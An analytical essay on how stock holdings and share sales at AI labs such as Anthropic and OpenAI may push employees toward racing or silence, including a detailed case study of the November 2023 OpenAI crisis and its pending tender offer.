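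Even a correct mean would be a poor guide to a typical employee's holding, because a few very large holdings pull it up. Suppose five employees hold $1 million, $4 million, $10 million, $25 million and $180 million. The mean is $44 million, but the median, or middle holding, is $10 million.

Anthropic's distribution seems similar. The investment firm Hill estimated that 2,800 employees each held more than $10 million. If so, the other 2,500 or so could hold at most $25 billion between them, and the better-off half would hold nearly 90% of the total.

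*There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) reports Hill's estimate that 598 non-founders have at least $100 million. Other reports say at least 400. These figures come from a model because the prospectus gives only totals. Differences in employees' wealth probably come mainly from when they joined. Early employees received options at very low prices, while recent recruits' grants have had much less time to grow.

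Some headlines gave a much larger figure of about $430 billion. That total includes the seven co-founders and uses the first day's closing price instead of the offer price.

The median holding matters more than the mean for predicting how most staff will behave. A typical holding of about $10 million is still many years' salary, so the first premise of the argument about racing, that staff hold stakes that are large compared with their wages, is true for about half of Anthropic's employees or more. But if a few hundred senior people set the lab's pace, their much larger holdings matter more.

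### How selling changes an employee's incentives

Selling shares makes an employee's wealth less dependent on the lab. Suppose she has $10 million in the lab's shares and $1 million in savings. If the lab's valuation halves, she loses $5 million, or 45% of her wealth. If she had first sold $6 million of shares and invested the money elsewhere, the same fall would cost her $2 million, or 18%, ignoring tax. She would also gain less if the valuation doubled, so she would have a weaker financial reason to want the lab to beat its rivals.

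A rising valuation can increase the value of an employee's stake faster than sales reduce it. An OpenAI employee with $20 million of units in December 2024 could have sold half to SoftBank. By August 2026 OpenAI's valuation had risen more than fivefold, so her remaining $10 million of units would have been worth about $54 million, ignoring dilution. That is more than she held before the sale, and any new grants would have increased her stake further.

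But she would also have had $10 million outside the company. Someone with that much money may care less about the next few million and find it easier to resign. A lab's leaders may not welcome this. Kanchwala writes in *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* that Dario Amodei reportedly worried that sudden wealth could distract staff from Anthropic's safety mission.

An upcoming sale makes events just before it unusually important to employees who plan to sell. Suppose a leadership dispute cuts a lab's valuation by 30%, and the valuation recovers six months later. An employee with no chance to sell in that period loses nothing, but one who had planned to sell $10 million of shares must accept $3 million less or wait, perhaps without knowing when the next sale will be.

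In a tender offer, an employee's incentive depends on whether the parties have agreed on the price. Before they agree, good news can raise it, so an employee who plans to sell has a reason to want a successful product launch. Clark noted that talks about a share sale at a $500 billion valuation came soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, though there is no sign that OpenAI timed the release to help the sale.

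After the parties agree on a price, more good news won't raise what an employee receives for the shares she is selling, but bad news could make the buyer withdraw, so she has a reason to want calm until the sale closes. OpenAI's staff were in this position in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman while a share sale valuing the company at $86 billion was pending.

The price of a listed share can change until the moment of sale. An Anthropic employee who plans to sell on December 15 would gain from any news that raises the price by then, including an impressive model release. If a rushed model caused an accident the following spring, she would lose nothing on the shares she had already sold. A sale date for listed shares can therefore encourage racing in a way that a fixed-price tender does not.

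This would matter most for people who can influence when a model comes out. Most employees can't, and market swings are likely to outweigh anything they do. Anthropic's share price rose 35% between November 25 and December 2, although Lee points out that the company's lock-up terms, spending commitments and voting structure had not changed.

Companies can weaken the effect by spreading sales out. If an employee sells $10 million of shares on one day, a temporary 30% fall that day costs her $3 million. If she sells them in ten equal parts on different days, the same fall affects only one part and costs her $300,000. Anthropic's staged lock-up gives its staff some of this protection. A recruit at OpenAI who must wait two years for a first sale may have much more money that depends on the share price on a single date.

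## Whether owning shares gives an employee a reason to race

Shares in a lab give an employee a reason to race only if speed raises the lab's valuation and her actions affect that speed. Ordinary work usually doesn't meet the second condition, because one person's effort hardly moves the share price. Equity more plausibly affects who joins a lab, who stays, and who reports problems.

### What investors pay for

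Investors don't pay for speed as such. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes said that to justify a $2 trillion valuation, Anthropic would have to turn surging use of its models into lasting revenue, keep its customers, and raise its profit margin from an estimated 44% to 70%. The research firm PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic on revenue quality, governance, capital efficiency, independence in computing and the durability of its competitive advantage. Neither list includes the pace of development or public safety.

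Speed matters indirectly, because customers may leave a lab whose models fall behind. A $2 trillion valuation would have been more than ten times the revenue Rolfes expected Anthropic to earn in 2028, so a large part of that price depends on the company still being a leader years from now. When Anthropic reported slower growth for the third quarter of 2026, the estimate of its value on prediction markets fell by only about 4%. Mowshowitz thinks the fall was small because traders already knew its models had slipped relative to competitors' models.

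Customers' trust also affects the share price. PitchBook put business customers at 80% of Anthropic's revenue, with more than 1,000 of them paying over $1 million a year, so a failure that drove many of them away could cost shareholders more than a delay would. But a model can be reliable for its customers and still endanger other people, for instance by helping criminals.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could lead some investors to discount the stock. If so, employees who own shares gain from anything that reassures investors that profit comes first. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. But a company seeking capital might write that way even if its staff owned no shares.

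By his reading, Anthropic also doesn't intend to slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. Shareholders have a reason to prefer that policy. If slowing down alone cut a lab's value by a fifth because customers moved to its rivals, an employee with $10 million of shares would lose $2 million. If every lab slowed down together, customers would have no better lab to switch to, and each lab could spend less on computing. Equity therefore gives employees a stronger reason to oppose slowing down alone than to oppose an industry-wide agreement.

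### How little one employee gains from her own work

An employee with $10 million of shares in a $500 billion company owns one fifty-thousandth of it. If she adds $1 billion to the company's value, she gains $20,000, and the other owners get the rest. Very few employees will ever add that much. If she works late for a year and adds $5 million, itself a remarkable achievement, her shares gain $100.

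Employee share ownership creates what economists call a free-rider problem. Every owner would benefit if all employees worked harder, but each employee gains so little from her own extra work that she is better off leaving it to the others.

The problem gets worse as a company grows, unless the employee's stake grows with it. Just before its listing, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026). An act that added $1 billion to a company's value would bring these gains:

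| Stake | Company's value | Holder's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $500 billion | $20,000 |
| $10 million | $1.4 trillion | About $7,000 |
| $100 million | $1.4 trillion | About $71,000 |
| $20 billion | $1.4 trillion | About $14 million |

The last row is roughly the position of an Anthropic co-founder. Founders can also make decisions that add or destroy far more than $1 billion in value, so the free-rider problem barely applies to them.

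It is also weaker when staff act together. Suppose half a lab's value depends on whether its employees threaten to resign. Then $5 million of the employee's $10 million stake is at risk, and so is half of each colleague's stake. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position when they signed their letter to the board in November 2023. One signature among hundreds rarely decides the outcome, but signing takes only a minute. If her signature has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being decisive, signing is worth $5,000 to her on average.

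One employee can also destroy value much more easily than she can create it. If she reveals a serious safety failure, she might take $10 billion off a $500 billion valuation. She would lose $200,000 on a $10 million stake, and her colleagues would lose money too, which gives them a reason to discourage her from revealing it.

### Does equity make people work harder?

Owning shares could make employees work harder, stay in their jobs longer, or be less willing to report problems, and the offer of shares could attract a particular kind of recruit. The evidence that equity makes employees work harder is weak, though companies often justify it on those grounds.

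Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, tested this justification with data on 216 American firms, nearly all of which gave options to most of their staff. Options expose employees to risk, and a firm has to compensate them for bearing it. Oyer and Schaefer assumed that each firm had chosen the most profitable size of grant, then calculated how much extra work the options would have to produce to be worth that cost.

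One example was a middle manager at a company with more than 10,000 employees and a value of over $50 billion. She received options worth $272,000, about three years' salary, but they covered only 0.00011% of the company. The risk of holding them cost her the equivalent of $22,600 a year. The grant would have been justified as an incentive only if it led her to produce an extra $63,500 a year through effort that cost her about two cents. The effort would have to cost her so little because her options would return only about seven cents of the $63,500 to her.

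Oyer and Schaefer rejected incentives as the explanation for giving options to all staff. They found it implausible because a firm could surely find a simpler way to reward work that was so valuable yet took employees almost no effort. In a 2001 draft of the paper, they had found that options had only trivial incentive effects below the top executives in any firm with about ten or more workers.

This result carries over well to AI labs. An employee with $10 million of equity in a $500 billion lab owns a fraction of her company about 18 times as large as that middle manager's. But she still receives only two cents of every $1,000 she adds to its value.

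Hochberg and Lindsey (2010), in *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance*, found that granting options to ordinary staff improved company profitability. They studied large and medium-sized listed American companies, along with some smaller ones, from 1997 to 2004. Companies whose employees had more to gain from a rising share price later earned higher profits relative to their assets. Because successful companies might grant more options, Hochberg and Lindsey used a statistical method meant to isolate the effect of the options themselves.

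The effect was small. According to NCEO's *New Study Shows Broad-Based Stock Option Plans Improve Performance*, moving from the bottom to the top quarter of companies, ranked by how much employees stood to gain, raised the return on assets by 0.17 percentage points. The effect appeared only in the half of companies with fewer employees. Hochberg and Lindsey suggest that co-workers cooperate more and monitor one another, which could partly overcome the free-rider problem.

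Another study from 2010 reached a different conclusion. Its co-author Nicole Bastian Johnson said that options improved performance when executives held them, but that there was no evidence of a similar effect for other employees (quoted in Innovations Report, *Stock Options Improve Executive Performance but Have Minimal Effect on Rank-and-File Workers*).

AI labs resemble the companies where Hochberg and Lindsey found an effect, since they have strong growth prospects and few employees relative to their value. But the effect was a higher return on assets, which a company can also achieve by avoiding expensive mistakes rather than by racing.

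Research on earnings manipulation is closer to the question. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019), Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western report that companies that gave ordinary staff more options also did more to inflate their short-term results through business decisions, such as producing too much inventory or offering customers overly generous credit. The link was stronger in companies with fewer employees and weaker in those with more independent boards.

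A lab could do something similar by releasing a model before it was ready to improve a quarter's revenue. But the study shows only a correlation between equity and manipulation, and it cautions that the extra work that options encourage may outweigh the harm.

### Who joins, and who stays

Oyer and Schaefer found more support for the idea that options attract optimists. They compared each firm's actual pay with an all-cash package that would have cost the firm the same. An employee who expected the share price to rise by 10% a year would have preferred cash at three of their four example firms. One who was fairly tolerant of risk and expected 25% a year would have preferred the options at 205 of the 216 firms.

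Equity can therefore give a company a more optimistic workforce without changing anyone's behaviour. At an AI lab, being optimistic about the shares means expecting AI to become extremely valuable and the lab to benefit from it, and not expecting an accident or strict regulation to get in the way. People who hold those views will probably be more comfortable with fast development, even if they never think about their shares at work.

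A lab's mission can attract people who worry about AI, and Anthropic recruits many of them. Oyer and Schaefer's data don't cover employees' attitudes to public safety. But the more valuable the equity becomes, the more it will appeal to people who don't care about the mission. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was worried about candidates who put money first, and that some applicants were paying more than $4,000 for private coaching for its interviews.

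Unvested equity also discourages people from leaving. Deferred cash could do this too, but Oyer and Schaefer point out that options tend to gain value when an industry is booming, which is also when rivals offer higher pay. They estimated that options could be cheaper than constantly adjusting salaries if market pay for middle managers moved by $5,000 to $20,000 within a few years.

This fits AI labs well, because a boom raises both their valuations and the offers their researchers receive.

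It is less clear that keeping staff speeds up the whole industry. A researcher who stays at Anthropic instead of moving to OpenAI helps one lab at the other's expense. Equity adds to the industry's total effort if she would otherwise have left the field. It can also keep worried employees at a lab, where they may be able to delay a dangerous release. But on the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that the company's newly rich staff would leave.

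### Does equity keep people quiet?

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) reports that companies accused of misreporting their finances gave ordinary employees more stock options during the years of alleged misreporting than other companies did, and more than they themselves gave in other years. The study covered 784 shareholder lawsuits filed against 663 American firms between 1996 and 2011.

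Its main comparisons, as the trade publication CFO reported them, are these:

| Group of firms | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all company stock |
|---|---|
| Firms accused of misreporting | 2.49% |
| Comparison firms | 1.62% |
| Accused firms with no whistleblower | 2.44% |
| Accused firms with a whistleblower | 1.37% |

The accused firms without a whistleblower had granted 78% more options than those with one. Rajgopal concluded in AthensCEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School* (2016) that even a small increase in equity can make an employee less likely to report wrongdoing.

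That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The published reply *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and says more research is needed to rule out other explanations. For example, a fast-growing company may grant more options and be more tempted to exaggerate its results. Its staff might stay silent because they like working there or don't know about the fraud.

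Owning shares could also have the opposite effect. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* explains that shareholders who plan to keep their shares for years should want to stop a fraud before it grows.

Even so, the most worrying effect of equity on safety at an AI lab is probably that it could keep employees silent. One disclosure can move the valuation, so the free-rider problem does little to weaken the incentive to stay quiet, and lab staff have much more to lose than most of the employees in the study. The comparison is inexact because financial fraud is illegal, while a lab may break no law by releasing a model that some of its staff consider unsafe. An employee with doubts about a model can also tell herself that her colleagues know better, which is harder to do with false accounts. These financial motives apply even where no contract forbids her to speak.

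### Chief executives and the dates when shares vest

The clearest evidence that equity changes business decisions concerns chief executives. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) compared periods when a lot of a chief executive's equity vested with periods when little did. It used pay data from 2006 to 2010 for American listed companies, with 26,724 quarterly observations.

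Chief executives tend to sell shares soon after they vest, which gives them a reason to care about the share price in that quarter. Boards had mostly fixed the vesting dates years in advance, so a company's current prospects were unlikely to explain any difference between those quarters and others.

When more equity vested, companies invested less in research, buildings and equipment. A typical increase in vesting equity (one standard deviation) was associated with a fall in investment growth equal to 0.2% of the company's total assets a year. This was 11% of average investment, or about $1.8 million a year at the median company. Companies were also more likely to issue positive earnings forecasts in quarters when more equity vested, and chief executives tended to sell shares just afterwards.

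Edmans and colleagues think chief executives most likely cut worthwhile investment to raise short-term profits. The executives may instead have cut waste, but that explanation is less convincing because the companies didn't become more efficient in other ways during those quarters.

The study supports the idea that sale dates can affect decisions at a lab, but it doesn't show that they would speed up AI development. The chief executives in the study cut research, and a lab that did the same might develop AI more slowly. The effect depends largely on what raises the share price. A lab's leaders might cut research that takes years to pay off, including safety research, if investors want profits, or rush out a new model if investors want proof that the lab is still ahead. The study also provides no evidence about ordinary employees, who don't set the research budget.

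### Would the risk of catastrophe make shareholders careful?

An AI catastrophe could make a lab's shares worthless, which might seem to give employees with large stakes an especially strong reason to be careful. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

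This reasoning is right for some accidents. If a model caused a disaster that bankrupted its developer but left most of the economy intact, employees would survive but their shares would become worthless. Someone with $10 million in the company would have a good reason to support more testing, unless she expected to sell before anything went wrong.

But shareholders don't bear most of the harm a disaster does to other people. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion is deciding whether to release a model early. Releasing early has a 99% chance of adding $20 billion to the lab's value and a 1% chance of causing an accident that destroys the company and does $10 trillion of damage to everyone else.

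On average, shareholders gain $19.8 billion from success and lose $5 billion from the risk of ruin, for a net gain of $14.8 billion. The average cost to everyone else is $100 billion. Courts could order the lab to pay for the damage, but it can't pay more than it has, and its shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. An employee with $10 million of shares would gain nearly $300,000 on average from a release that is terrible for society.

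A prospectus is written to describe risks to investors, so it can leave out risks to other people. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Anthropic's duty as a public benefit corporation may influence the board's decisions, but it doesn't change how much an employee gains when the share price rises.

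Human extinction is different, because the shareholders would die too. Extinction would make other assets, such as government bonds or property, as worthless as a lab's shares, so the risk of it gives investors no reason to prefer those assets. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that one Anthropic employee put the chance of extinction from AI at more than 10%. Even an investor who agreed might pay the full market price for Anthropic's shares.

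An employee has an overwhelming reason to avoid extinction whether or not she owns shares. Losing them wouldn't add to that reason, because she wouldn't be alive to spend the money. But the shares make her richer if development goes well, so for this kind of risk, equity increases what she gains from speed without making a mistake any worse for her.

The same is true of any loss she expects to suffer whatever her lab does. Suppose she believes a rival will soon build an equally dangerous system. If her lab slows down, she faces almost the same danger and her shares fall in value. She may decide she would rather own part of the lab that wins. If employees at every lab reason this way, they can all help create a danger that none of them wanted.

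### Do people who are already rich still respond to money?

An extra $1 million matters less to someone with $10 million than to someone with $100,000. But a lab's success raises the value of all its shares by the same percentage, so richer employees gain more dollars. Whether they care more or less about a 10% rise depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar to them falls as they get richer.

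The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how quickly extra money matters less as a person gets richer. At a coefficient of 1, a 1% increase in wealth matters as much to someone with $10 million as to someone with $1 million. Oyer and Schaefer cite 2.5 as a rough lower bound for the average person. At 2.5, the same percentage increase matters about 1/32 as much to the richer person. Employees who choose risky equity may be closer to 1, as Oyer and Schaefer assumed in their main calculation, so wealth may not weaken their incentives much.

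The chief executives studied by Edmans and colleagues had on average about $5.7 million of unvested equity, yet they still appear to have responded when much smaller amounts vested. But people who become chief executives may care more about money or success than the typical researcher does.

An employee who plans to give her wealth away could still want the share price to rise long after she has everything she wants for herself. If she wants to pay for medical treatment in poor countries, for example, her tenth million dollars may help nearly as many people as her first. An employee who joined a lab for altruistic reasons might therefore respond more strongly to its valuation than a colleague who only wanted a comfortable life.

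## The pending share sale in the November 2023 OpenAI crisis

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. By Monday night nearly all of them had signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned. The board took him back late on Tuesday, and the sale went ahead. Employees clearly had money at stake, but it is much harder to show that they signed because of it.

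### From dismissal to return

The venture capital firm Thrive Capital was leading the purchase. *Thrive Capital to Lead Purchase of OpenAI Employee Shares* (Clark) first reported a valuation of at least $80 billion. The eventual $86 billion was about three times the $28 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI in April, according to the trade publication HRKatha. An employee whose units were worth $1 million in the spring could now expect about $3 million for them, ignoring dilution. *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) reported that the offer was due to end in early December and that the buyers had not yet paid.

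Four directors voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell shares told The Information that they now expected the sale to be cancelled or the price to be lower. That night the sale looked likely to go ahead again, because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back.

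The weekend's talks failed, and on Sunday night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced it was hiring Altman and Brockman for a new AI unit and promised jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to join them.

Thrive was still pursuing the purchase on the assumption that it could get Altman back to OpenAI, according to one unnamed person quoted in South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The article added that the plans could be in jeopardy if he did not return, and Shontell called the deal "as good as dead" without him. Thrive declined to comment, so there is no public evidence that his return was a formal condition of the purchase, but employees could see that the sale was in danger.

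The staff letter became public on Monday. The signers said they would leave imminently unless the whole board resigned, two new lead independent directors joined, and Altman and Brockman returned. They also suggested two candidates for the board, according to VentureBeat. More than 500 of about 770 employees had signed when Shontell's article appeared, before 9 a.m. in California. By the end of the day the count had reached 747, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*.

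After Altman returned, The Information reported that the sale was on track to close in December, with investors buying up to $1 billion of stock and possibly more. OpenAI then gave employees an extra month, until January 5, 2024, to decide whether to sell. It also invited former employees to take part, The Information reported. Some investors had dropped out when the board dismissed Altman, but the others wanted enough shares to cover the deal, according to Ben's Bites' *Open AI gives employees more time to cash out their shares*. The sale still valued OpenAI at $86 billion, though the crisis had delayed it by a few weeks.

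### What employees stood to lose

The argument that money drove the letter is that employees held a great deal of equity, they were weeks away from selling some of it, and the sale seemed to depend on Altman.

Asplund estimated that an engineer with two years at OpenAI had about $8 million of units to sell. Salaries were far less of a worry, because a good researcher could have found another well-paid job within days. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and an investor told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff. But a new employer would not necessarily replace units that had tripled in value since April.

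The equity also showed signs of losing value. In the week before the dismissal, sellers were offering blocks of OpenAI's private shares at prices that valued the company at over $100 billion. That market dried up on Friday. Some investors considered writing their OpenAI holdings down to zero, although the South China Morning Post said this was probably meant to pressure the board.

The most direct evidence is an anonymous employee's remark to Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". The remark shows that at least one employee thought this way. It can look better supported than it is because DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) repeated it and several other outlets carried the same interviews.

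Investors had their own reasons to want Altman back. They were planning a second tender for early 2024, in which early investors could have sold some of their shares. Shontell understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the staff letter, though she didn't name the firm. If she was right, investors' financial interests influenced what the letter asked for, but that wouldn't show that employees signed to protect their own finances.

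The sale alone also can't explain the letter, because it was too small and many employees were too new to take part. At $8 million each, 125 sellers would have used up the whole $1 billion. At least 370 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had joined since its previous share sale, earlier in 2023, too recently for any of their units to have vested, so they had nothing to sell.

Only 23 employees had not signed by Monday night, so at least 347 of the 370 recent hires (94%) signed anyway.

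Newcomers also had a financial interest in OpenAI's survival. Someone who joined in the spring with a $2 million grant vesting over four years held units worth about $6 million at the new price. If OpenAI collapsed, a new employer might offer only another $2 million. The value of the equity could therefore have influenced almost everyone, and the chance to sell in December perhaps half the staff at most.

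### Other reasons to sign

The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. In their letter, staff complained that the directors had never produced evidence for their allegations, even though senior leaders had tried to address the board's concerns, according to PYMNTS. At one meeting, executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless the board explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey. Even Shear, whom the board had just appointed, said its handling of the dismissal had seriously damaged trust, and he promised an investigation.

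The board's conduct might have led employees to rebel even if they had held no equity. OpenAI's staff had lost their chief executive without warning, then got two interim replacements in three days, and nobody would tell them why. The letter also fits this explanation, since its signers said they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". But signers who wanted to protect their money would probably not have said so in a public letter.

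Many employees also seem to have been loyal to Altman and to each other. Staff posted the same sentence on social media, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman replied to several of them with hearts. The posts are weak evidence of loyalty, though, because posting required no sacrifice, and DailyAI suggested that they were a bargaining tactic.

The resignations of Brockman and three researchers on Friday are better evidence of loyalty. They left before Microsoft had offered anyone a job or there was a letter to sign, and each resignation put the sale at greater risk by making the company look weaker. Brockman told the podcast publisher Farnam Street that he and Altman spent the next morning at Altman's house planning a backup company called "Phoenix", so those who resigned may have expected to start again with Altman. But they gave up secure positions for an uncertain venture,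 which someone mainly interested in selling shares that December would probably not have done.

Carter (2023), in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk*, reported that several signers took a different risk because their US visas depended on their jobs. Carter took this as a measure of their loyalty, since they could lose the right to stay if they had to quit. They may also have had less flattering reasons to sign, such as expecting the board to give in or relying on Microsoft to employ them. And if they thought OpenAI was about to collapse, their visas were already in danger, and bringing Altman back was the best way to protect them.

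Peer pressure probably led some employees to sign the letter. Many felt pushed to sign, according to Best of AI's summary of the Business Insider interviews. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that the board should resign but refused to sign. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner noted the pressure and objected that the letter didn't ask for an independent new board. The letter did ask for two "independent" directors, but it also proposed names, so he may have doubted that they would be independent of Altman.

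This kind of pressure grows with the number of signatures. After 500 people have signed, a few hundred haven't, but after 740 only 30 are left, and if Altman returns he may wonder why they didn't sign. Toner said on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024) that employees were afraid of Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. She was defending her decision to dismiss him, but her account fits the reports of pressure.

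Finally, employees may have believed that OpenAI's mission required the company to survive. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return and that this would go against the mission. Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with it. Many employees must have found that outrageous, though it had some basis in OpenAI's Charter, which committed the company to giving up the race and helping a rival under some circumstances. But an employee who thought OpenAI was more careful than its competitors could sincerely believe the world would be worse off without it.

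This belief is especially hard to separate from money, because OpenAI's collapse would have both ended the employee's work on the mission and made her units worthless. She may not have known which loss bothered her more. Owning part of a company also makes it easier to believe that the world needs it.

Toner described the share sale as one of several reasons staff supported Altman's return. In her account, they heard that the only options were his immediate return with a board of his choosing or the destruction of the company. She said that some went along because they were "about to make a lot of money from this upcoming tender offer", while others loved their team, feared for their jobs or cared about their work. She had good reason to portray her opponents as greedy, so her inclusion of more sympathetic motives makes her account somewhat more credible.

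She also said that there were options besides these two. That weekend, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI, but practical obstacles soon ended the talks. A merger might have served the mission, but nobody could have told employees what their units would be worth afterwards.

### Testimony from Sutskever, who changed sides

Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's co-founders, sued the company, alleging that it had abandoned its nonprofit mission to enrich insiders. A jury found for OpenAI on May 18, 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Several of the people involved had to testify about that week, although the case wasn't about why employees had signed the letter.

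Sutskever's testimony is the most useful, because he voted to dismiss Altman on Friday and signed the letter by Monday. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records Musk's lawyer questioning him about his finances in October 2025. The lawyer asked whether, on the Saturday after the dismissal, he had worried about losing his equity. Sutskever replied, "I was not concerned." Sutskever's lawyer then instructed him not to say what the equity had been worth.

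Sutskever said at the trial in May 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). OpenAI's valuation had by then risen about tenfold since November 2023. If he had the same units at the time of the crisis, they were worth roughly $700 million, or somewhat more after allowing for dilution.

Sutskever risked hundreds of millions of dollars when he voted to dismiss Altman, but he may not have realised it. He testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". If that is true, he had little reason to fear for the share sale. His vote therefore doesn't prove that he was indifferent to money.

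At the trial he said he had changed sides to save OpenAI, which he feared the instability would destroy. He called the reversal "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Colleagues had also pressed him all weekend to change his mind. His explanation is plausible, and it fits what he wrote on social media at the time, that he had never meant to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite it. But he still owned a large stake when he testified and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, and few witnesses in that position would admit to acting for money.

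His evidence does weaken one of the other explanations. Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive on Friday. Most or all of the memo's screenshots had come from her, and she also signed the letter.

These two knew far more than their colleagues about why the board had acted, and they still asked for Altman back. The board's silence can't explain their signatures, although it may explain hundreds of others. Fewer employees might have signed if the board had explained itself more fully, but that wouldn't necessarily have kept the senior people on its side, whom other employees were likely to follow.

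The board had reasons for saying so little. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He also testified that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced, and that he had not spoken to any of the other employees the memo named as witnesses. The board relied so heavily on Murati's screenshots that it could hardly publish its evidence without exposing her.

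### Who signed, and when

Data on individual employees could help separate these motives. If the pending sale mattered most, employees with many vested units should have signed the letter more readily than newcomers with none. If loyalty mattered most, signing should have depended on how closely people had worked with Altman. If fear of standing out mattered most, people should have signed soon after their managers and teammates did.

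The final list is almost useless for this purpose because nearly everyone is on it. The signing rates of newcomers and longer-serving employees could differ by at most six percentage points. Money may have affected how strongly people felt, but the list can't show that.

The order of the signatures would be more informative. About 500 people signed by early Monday morning and almost 250 more during the day. The first group had less reason to worry about standing out by not signing, so their signatures are better evidence of what they wanted. If they held much more vested equity than the second group, the financial explanation would look stronger. But length of service could also explain that result, because longer-serving employees knew Altman better and tended to hold more senior jobs. A better test would compare employees who joined just before the cut-off for selling units with those who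 joined just after it.

OpenAI presumably has the records to match signatures to holdings, since it knows when it hired each person, how many units each one held and who later sold. Signers' names became public, so an outsider could look up many of their start dates, but not their holdings. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis. The trial didn't fill this gap either, since the main witnesses about that week were executives and directors, whose stakes and duties differed greatly from those of a typical engineer.

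How much each employee later sold might also indicate why she signed. An employee who sold as much as she could in January had probably cared about the sale, while one who kept everything had probably cared more about OpenAI's future or expected a higher price later. The reports of the completed sale don't give individual figures.

Business Insider's interviews are weak evidence of why employees signed the letter, because they included only people willing to talk to a journalist. Employees who felt uneasy about the letter may have been more willing than others, since those who signed out of loyalty had already made their point in public.

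### How equity made the threat believable

Whatever their motives, employees could force the board to act only if the directors believed they would leave. On Monday the directors were apparently still willing to find out whether they would. Equity normally keeps people in their jobs, but in this case it may have made them more willing to leave.

A hypothetical employee has units worth $8 million if the sale goes ahead as planned. If Altman stays away but most of her colleagues remain, buyers pay half as much. If most of her colleagues leave, her units are worth almost nothing. Microsoft offers her $5 million of its own stock to join Altman at the company.

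| Situation at OpenAI | If she stays | If she joins Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Altman returns | $8 million | $5 million |
| Altman stays away, most colleagues remain | $4 million | $5 million |
| Altman stays away, most colleagues leave | Almost nothing | $5 million |

The employee would rather have Altman back at OpenAI than work for Microsoft. But if he doesn't return, she does better by leaving, and the more of her colleagues leave, the more she gains by joining them. Her threat to leave is therefore believable, even though she hopes not to carry it out. Without Microsoft's offer, she would do better to stay if most of her colleagues did, and the board could reasonably expect the revolt to fade.

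Money could have decided the outcome even if it was nobody's motive for signing the letter. If every employee had signed purely out of loyalty to Altman, the directors could still have seen that employees had little to lose financially by leaving, because their units were already losing value and another employer was ready to hire them. If no other company had been hiring, the directors might have doubted that employees would leave, even if all of them had signed purely for money.

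Microsoft's offer was serious. According to The American Bazaar, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that within 24 hours the company had done the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ Altman's team, and that it estimated bringing people over would cost nearly $25 billion. That is almost 30% of the $86 billion valuation. Divided evenly among 770 employees, it would be about $32 million each, though Altman and the other leaders would presumably have received much more than a typical engineer.

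It is less clear that employees knew how much Microsoft was willing to spend. During the crisis, SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* predicted packages of more than $10 million for people who had been at OpenAI for several years. But Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and some employees doubted it would, according to Best of AI.

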